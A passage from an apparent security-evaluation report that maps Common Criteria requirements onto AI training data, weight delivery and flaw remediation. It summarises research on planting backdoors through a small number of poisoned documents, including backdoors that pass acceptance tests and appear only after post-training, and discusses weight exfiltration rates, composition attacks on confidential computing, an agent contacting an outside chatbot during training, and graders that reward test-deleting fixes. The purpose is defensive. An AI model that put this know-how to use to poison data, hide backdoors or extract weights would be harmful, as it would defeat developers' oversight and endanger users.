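| Filtering | Software removes spam and poor text, leaving 12 million pages | Filter version, thresholds and the number of pages each rule removed | Head of data quality |
| Deduplication | Software removes copies, leaving 8 million pages | Which copy it kept and which it dropped | Head of data quality |
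| Labelling | A small model tags each page by topic and quality, and contractors check a sample | Hash of the labelling model, instructions, and an identifier for each contractor | A reviewer outside the labelling team |
| Mixing | Staff decide how large a share each source has | Share and number of repeats for each source | Head of pre-training |
| Training job | The cluster reads the finished files | Signed manifest and a log of the files read | Run manager, after comparing the hashes |

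An evaluator could test these records in both directions. She might pick 50 pages from the finished files and trace each back to its download, then pick 50 downloaded pages and find out what happened to each. The pipeline dropped 32 million pages, and each should have a recorded reason.

A web address alone is a poor record because the page may change the next day, so the crawler should hash each page on arrival. The filtering code needs as much control as the training code, because someone who loosened one threshold could readmit millions of pages without adding a file to the collection. The mixing record matters because if staff include a trusted source four times, the model also trains on any malicious page in it four times.

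CMC.5 bars people from accepting their own work. No employee wrote the web pages, so a sensible version of the rule would bar whoever chose the source or wrote the filter from accepting them.

### What acceptance means for a part

Suppose a company that makes payment terminals buys keypad controllers from another firm. The order specifies the controller's functions, electrical limits and firmware hash. On delivery, an engineer tests a sample against the specification, compares the firmware hash, and accepts or rejects the shipment. A hidden circuit could still pass all of the tests, but the engineer at least knows what the part should do.

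A web page has no specification. The developer can check that a page came from a particular site and that nobody altered it in transit. These authenticity and integrity checks are useful when the supplier is honest and the danger is tampering along the way, but on the open web the supplier may be the attacker, and a poisoned page the attacker wrote will pass both.

One of the MSSR's rules for hardware with a protective casing also works well for training data. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, evaluators need not visit every factory that makes a component, but they must visit the final assembly site, where staff verify incoming security-relevant parts. Nobody could audit everyone who wrote 40 million pages, but the staging area is the counterpart of the assembly site, so an evaluator should visit it even if she visits no other part of the data pipeline.

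### How little poison is enough

The best evidence on poisoned training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

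The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination three times.

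Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

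The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In the first, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data there from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

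The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and Anthropic cautions that the trend may not hold at larger sizes or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main run would survive realistic post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command, and they tested two kinds of trigger for it. With the more effective kind, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts at the smallest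 size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. With the other kind, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text and varied the poisoned share, so their experiment does not replicate the fixed-number result. But in both papers, larger models were no safer. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed some effect when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues ran each of these lower-rate experiments only once, so the figure is tentative.

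The paper's other measurements suggest that acceptance testing could miss the attack. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. The attack rarely worked straight after the main training run, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged during the clean post-training. A developer who tested the last checkpoint of the main run before accepting it for post-training would probably have passed it.

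The percentage does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted data rose. They found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. If the damage depended smoothly on the corrupted share, a would normally be 2, and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples contain much of the useful information. In that model, a is below 2, so small amounts of corruption do more harm than a smooth dependence would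 predict.

A developer could therefore set a percentage limit for general quality, such as no more than 0.1% corrupted text. That limit would be useless against backdoors, because poisoned text making up 0.00016% of the data would fall below almost any enforceable limit.

Sampling does not solve the problem either. Souly's largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and would need to read about 720,000 for an even chance. A trial run on a random 1% of the corpus would probably miss them too, because the sample would contain only two or three poisoned documents and a small model trained on it would probably behave normally.

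### Staging, screening and review

The SL5 draft contains the most detailed published rules for screening training data. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to arrive in a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors then check it for poisoning and other attacks on AI models. The rule covers every type of data that a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for riskier types such as training data. Only data that passes may move to internal systems, and the rest must stay in quarantine.

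People review the quarantined data, along with ambiguous cases and files that the detectors could not process. The developer may have them review all of it or only a sample large enough to check how well the detectors work. At frontier scale, only a sample is realistic. At 20 tokens per parameter, the example's one-trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion documents. If the detectors wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, a full review would include 20 million harmless documents.

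The draft is inconsistent about what else people must review. Its overview implies that all external data stays in staging until human review is complete, but the control requires review only of data the detectors have flagged. Under the control, no one would review a poisoned document that the detectors missed. An evaluator should also ask for a random sample of the data that passed. The sample would reveal a detector that often misses attacks, although it would be unlikely to contain any of 250 poisoned documents.

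Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that robust detection is an open research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in detection research but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The draft also leaves open how to test or certify a detector, so an evaluator could confirm that one ran on every file but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether it was good enough. For accelerators, by contrast, the draft names functions that the developer can test before accepting a shipment.

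The rule most likely to help later requires the developer to record which detector version screened which data, so that it can scan the data again when detectors improve. This supports Anthropic's argument that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The argument is sound only if the developer has kept the data, since a better detector can't scan pages that were deleted after training.

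### Model-generated data

RAND's guide to the AI life cycle lists external vendors, open sources and synthetic data (text that a model generates) as the main sources of training data.

For synthetic data, the record should include the prompts, the settings, the filters used to select outputs, and the hash of the generating model. The developer should also keep the generated text, because the same model and prompt can produce different text on different hardware.

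The SL5 staging rule applies to external data, so text the developer's own model writes inside the network could go straight into the next training set. Yet that model may have learned from poisoned pages or may be misaligned. The guidance on detectors covers anything an AI model could take as input, but it belongs to a control on transfers between security domains, and internal text might never move between domains. A cautious developer would screen synthetic data the same way as web pages and would not let the model that generated it, or a copy of that model, approve it.

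### Reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment gives a model a task, tools, and a grader that scores the result. For example, the model might have to repair a program, and the grader might run tests on the repair. An environment is mostly software, so treating it as source code makes much more sense than treating a web page that way.

The developer can also test an environment before accepting it. Staff can submit a correct repair, a wrong one and one that deletes the tests in order to pass, and confirm that only the correct repair earns the reward. This comes close to checking a part against a specification, although a model may find a way to cheat that the staff did not anticipate. The acceptance record should also list every outside system the environment lets the model contact, because an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run in September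 2026.

### Contractors and data sellers

Contractors write many of the example answers that developers use in post-training. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate these firms, though they add that the practicality of doing so has been studied less than that of poisoning web pages. They also cite Wan and colleagues, who needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. A contractor who wrote 40 examples a day would produce 100 in less than three days.

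Whether such a firm counts as a development site probably depends on what it does. The Joint Interpretation Library defines a developer as an entity that offers services and takes part in development and production, at any step before delivery to the customer. A firm that writes answers to order for a particular model seems to meet that definition, because its staff produce part of the implementation and may see unreleased versions of the model. Its offices would then need the same kind of audit as a mask shop. A firm that sells the same finished dataset to anyone is more like a component factory, and an evaluator could reasonably examine only how the developer checks the data when it arrives.

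Labelling firms may hire other firms, so the contract has to cover subcontractors as well as the first supplier. For hardware suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues require security terms to pass down to relevant subcontractors, and they assign outside developers' staff to the same five sensitivity levels as employees. Both rules would extend naturally to labelling firms. The developer should also store an identifier for each example's author, so that if it later finds a dishonest contractor, it can remove everything that person wrote and identify the models trained on it.

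### Provenance when nobody can judge the content

RAND includes data provenance and dataset supply-chain security in all four phases of its life cycle: design, development, deployment and operation. The later phases matter because a developer may learn that a source was poisoned long after releasing a model. The developer then needs to know which models were trained on that source, how many times, and with which filters.

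A manifest with one line per document would make such a search possible. Each line could hold the document's hash, source, collection date, detector version and mixing share, and the name of the person who accepted its batch. At 200 bytes per line, 20 billion documents would need about 4 terabytes. The text would take roughly 80 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, so the manifest would add about 5% to the storage.

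Provenance is much weaker as a reason to trust a document in the first place. Wikipedia has a good reputation and a public history of every edit. But according to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, more than twice the share poisoned in most of Hu's experiments. A rule that accepted reputable sources without screening would let the manipulated pages through.

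The value of a provenance record therefore depends on whether it identifies someone accountable for the content. A contractor's examples can be traced to a named person under contract, but a web page may be traceable only to a domain name and a date. Those details are enough to remove the page later, but they give little information about who wrote it or why.

A developer could still pass the configuration management requirements, because the evaluator checks that acceptance criteria exist and that staff follow them, and staff can follow a criterion such as "screened with detector version 7, nothing found". ALC_DVS.2 would be harder to satisfy if the certifying body applied it to incoming data. The developer would have to argue that its screening is sufficient against an attacker with high attack potential, and no published detector supports that claim. The certifying body might instead decide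 that ALC_DVS does not apply, since someone who poisons a public web page never enters a development site. The vulnerability analysis of the finished model would then be the last chance to find the backdoor, and the evaluator would have to look for it without knowing the trigger.

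## Model weights handed to a partner

A developer may give a finished model's weights to a cloud company that serves the model, a firm that tests it, or a customer with its own data centre. Every transfer creates a copy outside the developer's sites. The Common Criteria delivery family, ALC_DEL, covers these transfers, although its main purpose is to make sure the customer receives the genuine product.

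### What ALC_DEL.1 requires

ALC_DEL has one component, which requires the developer to document all the procedures necessary to keep the TOE secure on its way to the customer, and to use them. The documentation should cover the whole product, but different parts can be delivered in different ways. For example, the weights might go over a private link and the safeguard classifiers as an ordinary software download. The procedures also apply to storage along the way, such as on a server where packaged files are held before being sent.

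Ordinary commercial practice can be enough. Common Criteria mentions shrink-wrap, security tape and sealed envelopes as possible packaging, and allows delivery by post, email or download. The measures needed depend on the type of product, the attack potential it must resist and the objectives in its ST, so a developer that claimed AVA_VAN.5 would find it hard to justify delivery in a sealed envelope.

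The evaluator reads the documentation and then looks for signs that staff follow it. She can visit the site that ships the product, examine a copy during or after delivery, order her own copy through the usual channel, or ask customers how theirs arrived. If the developer has not delivered anything yet, she can request a dry run. A dry run would suit model weights well because the developer could send 2 terabytes of random numbers through every step without putting the model at risk.

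Under the methodology, delivery documents should focus on integrity, which matters for every product. Checksums and signatures let the customer detect a changed or substituted file. Confidentiality matters only for some products, and the developer can protect it with encryption. For weights, integrity and confidentiality would be closer to equal in priority, since tampering harms the customer and copying harms the developer.

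A developer would probably find it easier to justify secrecy under ALC_DEL than under ALC_DVS. Under ALC_DVS, an evaluator who finds site security inadequate should point to a potential exploitable vulnerability. The ALC_DEL work unit on delivery has no such condition. It refers the evaluator to the ST's security objectives and allows for deliveries that need to be confidential. The developer would still need an accepted security objective for keeping the weights secret.

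### The customer's acceptance steps

A signature helps only if the recipient checks it. The preparative procedures family, AGD_PRE, therefore requires the developer to tell customers how to accept and install the product securely. At a minimum, the customer should check that every part listed in the ST has arrived in the correct version. Where applicable, the instructions should also explain how to detect an altered or fake copy.

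For a model, the evaluated product could include the weights, tokenizer, classifiers and system prompt. A partner that loaded the right weights with an older version of the classifier would not have the evaluated product, even if every file was genuine.

The evaluator has to follow the instructions herself, using only what the developer supplies. If the instructions include a step to verify the manifest but omit where to find the public key, she will get stuck where the partner would. The instructions should also cover what to do when a step fails. If one file out of 300 has the wrong hash, the partner needs to know whether to download it again or stop and call the developer.

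The acceptance check does not apply if the developer's delivery procedures do not allow for it, and the evaluator then treats it as satisfied. People who use a model over the internet receive no weights to accept. But the cloud company that runs the service does receive them, so a developer should write the acceptance steps for that company.

### Four kinds of recipient

Common Criteria does not discuss recipients of model weights, so the classifications below are inferences.

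| Recipient | Closest role | Family that covers the transfer | What follows for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host serving a finished model | Customer, unless it also does production work | ALC_DEL | No site visit by default, so the developer needs audit rights in the contract |
| Outside firm testing an unreleased model on its own machines | Development site | ALC_DVS | A visit, or a site certificate that the evaluator can reuse |
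| Customer running the model on its own premises | Customer | ALC_DEL | No site visit, and the ST states what the premises must provide |
| The public | Customer | ALC_DEL | No audit of recipients |

The cloud host is the hardest to classify because one company can have two roles. If it only loads finished files and answers requests, it resembles a customer. But it might also convert the weights to a less precise format that runs faster on its accelerators. That would be production, so the site where it converts them could count as a development site. The developer could avoid the problem by converting the weights itself and sending files that the host must not change.

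Treating the host as a customer makes the evaluation cheaper but leaves a valuable copy of the weights unaudited. A developer that wanted an audit could include the serving system in the TOE or pay for a separate inspection. Either way, it would have to negotiate access before sending the weights, because it would have little leverage afterwards.

A testing firm that receives an unreleased model takes part in development, so its office needs an audit. The audit could cost more than a short test is worth, which is a good reason to let the firm test the model on the developer's machines. The same reasoning applies to the Common Criteria laboratory, which would otherwise need its own copy of the weights.

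When a customer runs the model on its own premises, the evaluator assumes that the site meets the conditions in the ST. The developer must explain those conditions, including physical measures, staff procedures and network connections, in the user guidance. The evaluator checks the explanation but does not inspect the customer's building. If the guidance requires a locked room and the customer uses an open office, the certificate remains valid, but its assumptions do not hold for that customer.

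Publishing the weights removes any reason to keep their delivery secret. The developer should still sign the files, because others may repost altered copies under the same name. The developer cannot recall published copies if someone later finds a flaw.

### One transfer to a cloud host

Suppose the developer of the one-trillion-weight model hires a cloud company to serve it for two years. The weights take up 2 terabytes. The company will run the model in confidential virtual machines, where the processor encrypts memory and isolates it from the company's software and administrators.

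NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the central part of such a transfer. The model's owner supplies encrypted weights and a hardened software image, and the operator starts the image on approved hardware. A key-release service provides the decryption key only after the hardware and software pass attestation. The steps below add approvals and records to that design, and the numbers are illustrative.

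1. Two people approve the transfer, one of them a custodian of the weights. Their signed approval states the model's hash, the recipient, the data centre and the number of copies allowed.
2. The developer encrypts the files with a new key that it uses only for this host, signs the manifest and sends the files over a private link. It keeps the manifest, the key's identifier and a record of the bytes sent.
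3. The host starts the image on 40 servers. Each server returns an attestation report containing a random number that the developer has just supplied, so the host cannot reuse an old report. The developer compares the reports with its list of approved hardware, firmware and software, and keeps both the reports and the results.
4. The key-release service sends the key to the servers that passed. Its log has an entry for each release and each refusal.
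5. Software inside the protected machines decrypts the files, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the manifest. Each server signs its result.
6. A named employee of the host signs a receipt for the model, its version and the time of arrival. Both companies keep a copy.
7. The developer enters all these records in an append-only log. The host holds a second copy, so neither company can alter the history unnoticed.
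8. The contract permits five running copies, each spread over eight servers, and one encrypted copy in storage. A server needs the key again whenever it restarts, so the developer can compare the key-release log with the list of permitted servers.
9. When the contract ends, the developer destroys the key, and the host stops the servers and erases the files. The developer keeps a record of the key's destruction, and the host signs a statement that it has no other copy.

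ALC_DEL.1 would probably require only some of these measures. Encryption, the signed manifest and the check on arrival clearly belong to delivery or acceptance. The limit on copies and the deletion at the end apply after the customer has accepted the weights, so a developer would have to require both by contract.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest using a technical control for the approval, such as split knowledge, in which neither person has enough of the secret to act alone. This is stronger than two signatures on a form, because an administrator could ignore the form. The NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for the same two people to collude.

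The approval, manifest, attestation results and key-release log are the most useful evidence because the developer can rely on them without trusting the host. The receipt and the deletion statement depend on the host's honesty. Destroying the key does not affect a decrypted copy taken during the two years, and no record can prove that such a copy does not exist. The log can show only that the developer never released the key to an unapproved machine, so the evaluator still has to assess how well the approved machines protected the weights.

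### Transfer times and the SL5 limit

The speed of the link makes a large difference to both delivery and theft.

- Size of the weights: 2 TB = 2,000,000 megabytes = 16,000 gigabits
- At 10 gigabits per second: 16,000 ÷ 10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
- At 1 megabyte per second: 2,000,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

On the faster link, a thief who started at midnight would have the whole model before 12:30 a.m., so staff who read the security alerts at 8 a.m. would be too late to stop the theft. On the slower link, staff would have more than three weeks to notice it.

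The SL5 draft turns this difference into a rule by requiring hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so the limit still applies if an attacker takes over the software or nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit. Each developer has to choose one based on the size of its model and how long a theft should take. For a theft of 2 terabytes to take a year, the limit would have to be about 63 kilobytes per second.

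A model can still do useful work behind such a limit because its answers are much smaller than its weights. At about 4 bytes per token, 63 kilobytes per second is nearly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 people at 50 tokens per second each. According to the draft, removing the model's intermediate reasoning or combining results before they leave the enclave could save capacity, but the method fails if the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model.

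A developer could easily set the limit too high by basing it on the size of the file it ships. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the model to 0.5 terabytes, often with only a modest loss of quality. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could take that version in under six days. The number of enclaves matters too. If ten enclaves held the same model, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth of the full weights from each in about 2.3 days.

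The limit also affects the developer. Sending the full model to a second enclave at 1 megabyte per second would take the same 23 days, and the draft forbids a direct network connection between enclaves. Transfers above the limit must therefore travel on encrypted physical media with suitable safeguards. This can still be fast, since a courier who drives for four hours with 2 terabytes moves data at an average of 139 megabytes per second, not counting the time to copy it onto and off the drives.

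Shipping the weights on an encrypted drive makes theft harder, because a thief has to carry the drive past the guards and can't read it without the key. The developer should send the key separately, after the destination has passed attestation. A drive also suits the older delivery methods in Common Criteria, such as tamper-evident seals, which can show that somebody opened the package.

The rule hampers training across several sites, where machines need to exchange large updates constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues think it could make such training infeasible. They mention carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative, and ask whether long-distance links can be secured well enough to relax the rule. The rule would not apply to the cloud host in the worked example, because an SL5 network cannot serve the public.

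### Weights delivered to Los Alamos

OpenAI has delivered a model to a customer's own machines in a similar way. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The passage appears in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

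Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, for researchers at three national laboratories. Under the Common Criteria categories, Los Alamos would be a customer. It has strong security, but an evaluator working for OpenAI would have no automatic right to inspect Los Alamos.

Guards and locked cases protect the weights in transit. For ALC_DEL, an evaluator would also want to know who held the keys, who signed for the cases, and whether someone compared the hashes after installation. The evaluator would need to consider later changes at the site too. According to Keating, Venado moved to the secure network in August, about three months after the weights arrived. That change probably made the weights safer, but another customer could move a model to a less secure network.

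### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Two earlier models leaked through people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. In early March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

The LLaMA leak concerns the part of ALC_DEL.1 that covers confidentiality. ALC_DEL usually aims to ensure that recipients get genuine files, and the approved researchers could all have received genuine files despite the leak. Encrypting the download would have protected the weights only until a researcher decrypted them, and afterwards their secrecy depended on every recipient. If an ST had claimed that the weights would stay secret, an evaluator should have questioned a procedure that gave readable files to a large and growing group.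 People who used the leaked link also had an integrity problem, because they needed a trustworthy hash from Meta to tell whether someone had changed the files.

In January 2024, an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked version was watermarked and quantised, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision.

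The Miqu leak is relevant to the requirement that delivery procedures make it possible to identify the TOE. A hash identifies an exact file, so it no longer matches after someone quantises the weights. A watermark in the weights may survive quantisation and show whose copy leaked, if the developer gives each customer a different one. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. Even a perfect watermark would only have helped Mistral trace the leak afterwards.

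Both leaks happened after delivery, so Meta and Mistral could have followed good ALC_DEL procedures and still lost control of the weights. Attested key release could have made copying harder, because the recipients' staff would have handled only encrypted files. It would also have made the models less useful to researchers who wanted to examine or modify the weights, and supporting that research was an important reason for sharing LLaMA.

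### Confidential computing in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have published designs or products that use this kind of protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes design principles and security risks for running models on protected hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presented the work as a way to better secure its weights and its users' data. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) called the work a research collaboration. Anthropic's announcement is therefore evidence of interest, but it does not establish that the company's cloud partners already hold its weights this way.

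Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, is based on this idea. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs models in confidential virtual machines whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. An Intel service checks the attestation evidence, so customers do not have to rely on the cloud operator's report.

The software company Red Hat recommends packaging the model in an encrypted container image that stays unreadable until it reaches an attested machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* also argues that attestation must be mutual when both the model and the user's data are private. Mutual attestation makes sense for a cloud host, because the developer needs proof before releasing the weights and the user needs proof before sending a prompt.

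*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines attestation of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. The prototype is meant to let users verify the parts independently instead of trusting one company for the whole system.

Speed may not be a serious obstacle. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a private chat system on an attested H100 and found the added delay negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights, and encrypting the traffic between them could add delays that a test on one H100 would not reveal.

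The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. This is one author's view, and an evaluator would need each host's actual configuration.

### What attestation cannot establish

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (information that leaks through effects such as timing or power use). Cohere's *Security Model* likewise excludes power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing of chips. These exclusions are important when the recipient is a cloud host, because the host owns the building and its technicians can open the machines. Attestation therefore protects the weights much better from a host's remote administrator than from an employee who has tools and several hours alone with the server.

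Attestation also doesn't show that the software it identifies is safe. NVIDIA's list of unprotected cases includes flaws in the program that runs the model and a malicious software image from the model's provider. If an approved program lets a user read the server's memory through a specially written request, the attestation report will still be valid. The developer should test the program before adding it to the approved list, and remove old versions as soon as someone finds a serious flaw.

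NVIDIA's list of exceptions also includes a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, who could approve an unsafe machine and send it the key. Encryption would not help in that case. In the worked transfer, the two-person rule should therefore apply to changes to the list of approved servers as well as to the first delivery. Otherwise, one employee could add a forty-first server after the initial approval.

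Thiergart and colleagues identify a subtler problem, the composition attack, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data. One operation might copy a block of weights into a working area, and another might export that area as if it contained ordinary results. Each operation would pass a signature check. Ascend-CC, a research design, attests the sequence of tasks as well as the software, and does not need to trust the host's processor. A developer could instead allow only combined programs that it has checked for such leaks, but the system would be more complicated to build.

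Confidential computing does not guarantee availability either. Cohere notes that the operator can stop the environment and observe the timing and size of messages. Stopping the service doesn't expose the weights, but a hospital that depended on the model would need a second host or another plan.

For a high-security transfer, the evaluator should therefore combine attestation records with a physical inspection. The inspection can focus on what the records don't show, such as who can reach the racks, whether cameras cover them, and what happens to servers sent out for repair.

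### When a partner builds on the weights

The composition family, ALC_COMP, covers products that combine components from different developers. Common Criteria calls the underlying part the base component and the part that relies on it the dependent component. On a Java Card, a smartcard that runs small applications, the card's platform is the base component and a payment application could be the dependent component. A composite product integrator puts them together.

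ALC_COMP.1 requires evidence that the evaluated version of the dependent component is installed on the evaluated version of the base. It also requires the two developers' delivery procedures to be compatible with the integrator's acceptance procedures. If the model developer sends a signed manifest but the integrator has no step for checking it, the procedures are incompatible, even if each company followed its own.

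Suppose a company uses the trillion-weight model in a product for hospitals. How well ALC_COMP fits depends on what the company does to the weights.

| What the company does | What happens to the original weights | Fit with ALC_COMP |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an application around the model | They stay the same | Good |
| Trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights | They stay the same, but the model behaves differently | Reasonable for versions, weaker for behaviour |
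| Fine-tunes the whole model | Most or all of them change | Poor |

In the first case, the application and the model can each report a version number. The methodology calls this technical evidence and recommends it. The integrator must also provide organisational evidence, such as configuration lists that identify both versions. For a model, the lists should include the hash of the weights, because the version number it reports could come from a label that nobody updated.

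An adapter is a harder case. The original weights keep their hash and the adapter gets its own, so the evaluator can confirm both versions. But an adapter may weaken the model's refusals or otherwise change its answers. ALC_COMP covers versions and procedures, so the evaluator would need to examine and test the combined product separately to find such changes.

Full fine-tuning replaces the evaluated weights with new ones. The integrator could use a provenance record to prove that training started from the right file, but the product would no longer contain the evaluated version. It would make more sense to treat the result as a new TOE and the hospital-software company as its developer. The company would then have to document its own training sites, data and checkpoints. Miqu is an earlier example, because Mensch said that Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2. Customers could have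 learned where the training started from a "based on Llama 2" label, but an evaluation of Llama 2 would not have covered Mistral's changes.

ALC_COMP also requires the integrator to use the configuration parameters that both developers prescribe. For the hospital product, the model developer might require a particular safeguard classifier, a minimum threshold for blocking requests and a fixed section of the system prompt. The integrator could leave some of these settings to the hospital, but the product's guidance would then have to state them. In the methodology's Java Card example, the card issuer sets the required parameters and verifies the application's digital signature. A hospital's IT department might similarly have to install the classifier and confirm that it works before any doctor uses the model.

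## The ROCA flaw and how certified products are corrected

Acceptance checks can confirm that a customer received the evaluated product, but that product may still contain a flaw nobody has noticed. The flaw remediation family, ALC_FLR, covers how the developer handles reported flaws. ROCA, a weakness researchers found in certified security chips in 2017, is a well-documented example.

### What ALC_FLR requires

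Each component includes the requirements of the one before. The last column gives possible examples for a chip maker.

| Component | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_FLR.1, basic flaw remediation | Procedures for tracking every reported security flaw in each release, recording its effect and the progress of a correction, and getting information and corrections to users | A flaw database and published advisories |
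| ALC_FLR.2, flaw reporting procedures | A way for users to report suspected flaws, rules for acting on every report, and safeguards against a correction that introduces a new flaw | A security contact address and tests of each correction |
| ALC_FLR.3, systematic flaw remediation | A timely response, automatic distribution of flaw reports and corrections to registered users who may be affected, and named points of contact | A list of card makers who receive every warning |

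A developer can meet ALC_FLR.1 without giving outsiders any way to report a flaw. ALC_FLR.3 requires a timely response but doesn't set a number of days. The developer may warn users before it has a correction, even if the only advice is to switch the product off. "Automatic" distribution can mean that staff send messages by hand, as long as a procedure ensures they do.

The evaluator examines the developer's flaw remediation procedures before most flaws come to light. According to Common Criteria, nobody can determine at that point whether the developer will follow them. ALC_FLR.3 on a certificate is therefore evidence that the developer has a plan, but it gives little indication of how fast the developer will respond to a real flaw.

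### How the chips generated weak keys

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. An RSA public key contains a large number, N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can recover p from N can compute the private key and sign documents as the key's owner.

Finding large random primes takes a small chip a long time, so the German chip maker Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the method dates from 2000 and came into use about ten years later. Germany's BSI certified it as part of a software library that Infineon supplied to card makers.

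Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out from a large number of keys that every prime had the same form:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), and anyone can calculate it. Only k and a are secret, and both are small. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but k has 37 bits and a has 62. An attacker therefore faces 99 bits of uncertainty instead of 256.

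This structure also leaves a fingerprint. The remainder when N is divided by M is always a power of 65537 (reduced modulo M), which almost never happens with an ordinary key. Testing a key for this takes microseconds, so both owners and attackers can quickly identify weak keys.

To break a key, the attacker guesses a and then uses an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which can recover a prime from about half of its bits. Guessing a for a 2,048-bit key would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts. But M fixes far more of the prime than the algorithm needs, so Nemec and colleagues replaced it with a smaller number that divides M. That reduced the number of guesses to about 21 billion, at roughly a fifth of a second each.

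The times below are worst cases on one processor core, and average times are half as long. CRoCS, the research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that led the work, gives the costs of rented computing in its *Public disclosure*.

| Key length | Time on one core | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |
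| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Impractical |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Impractical |

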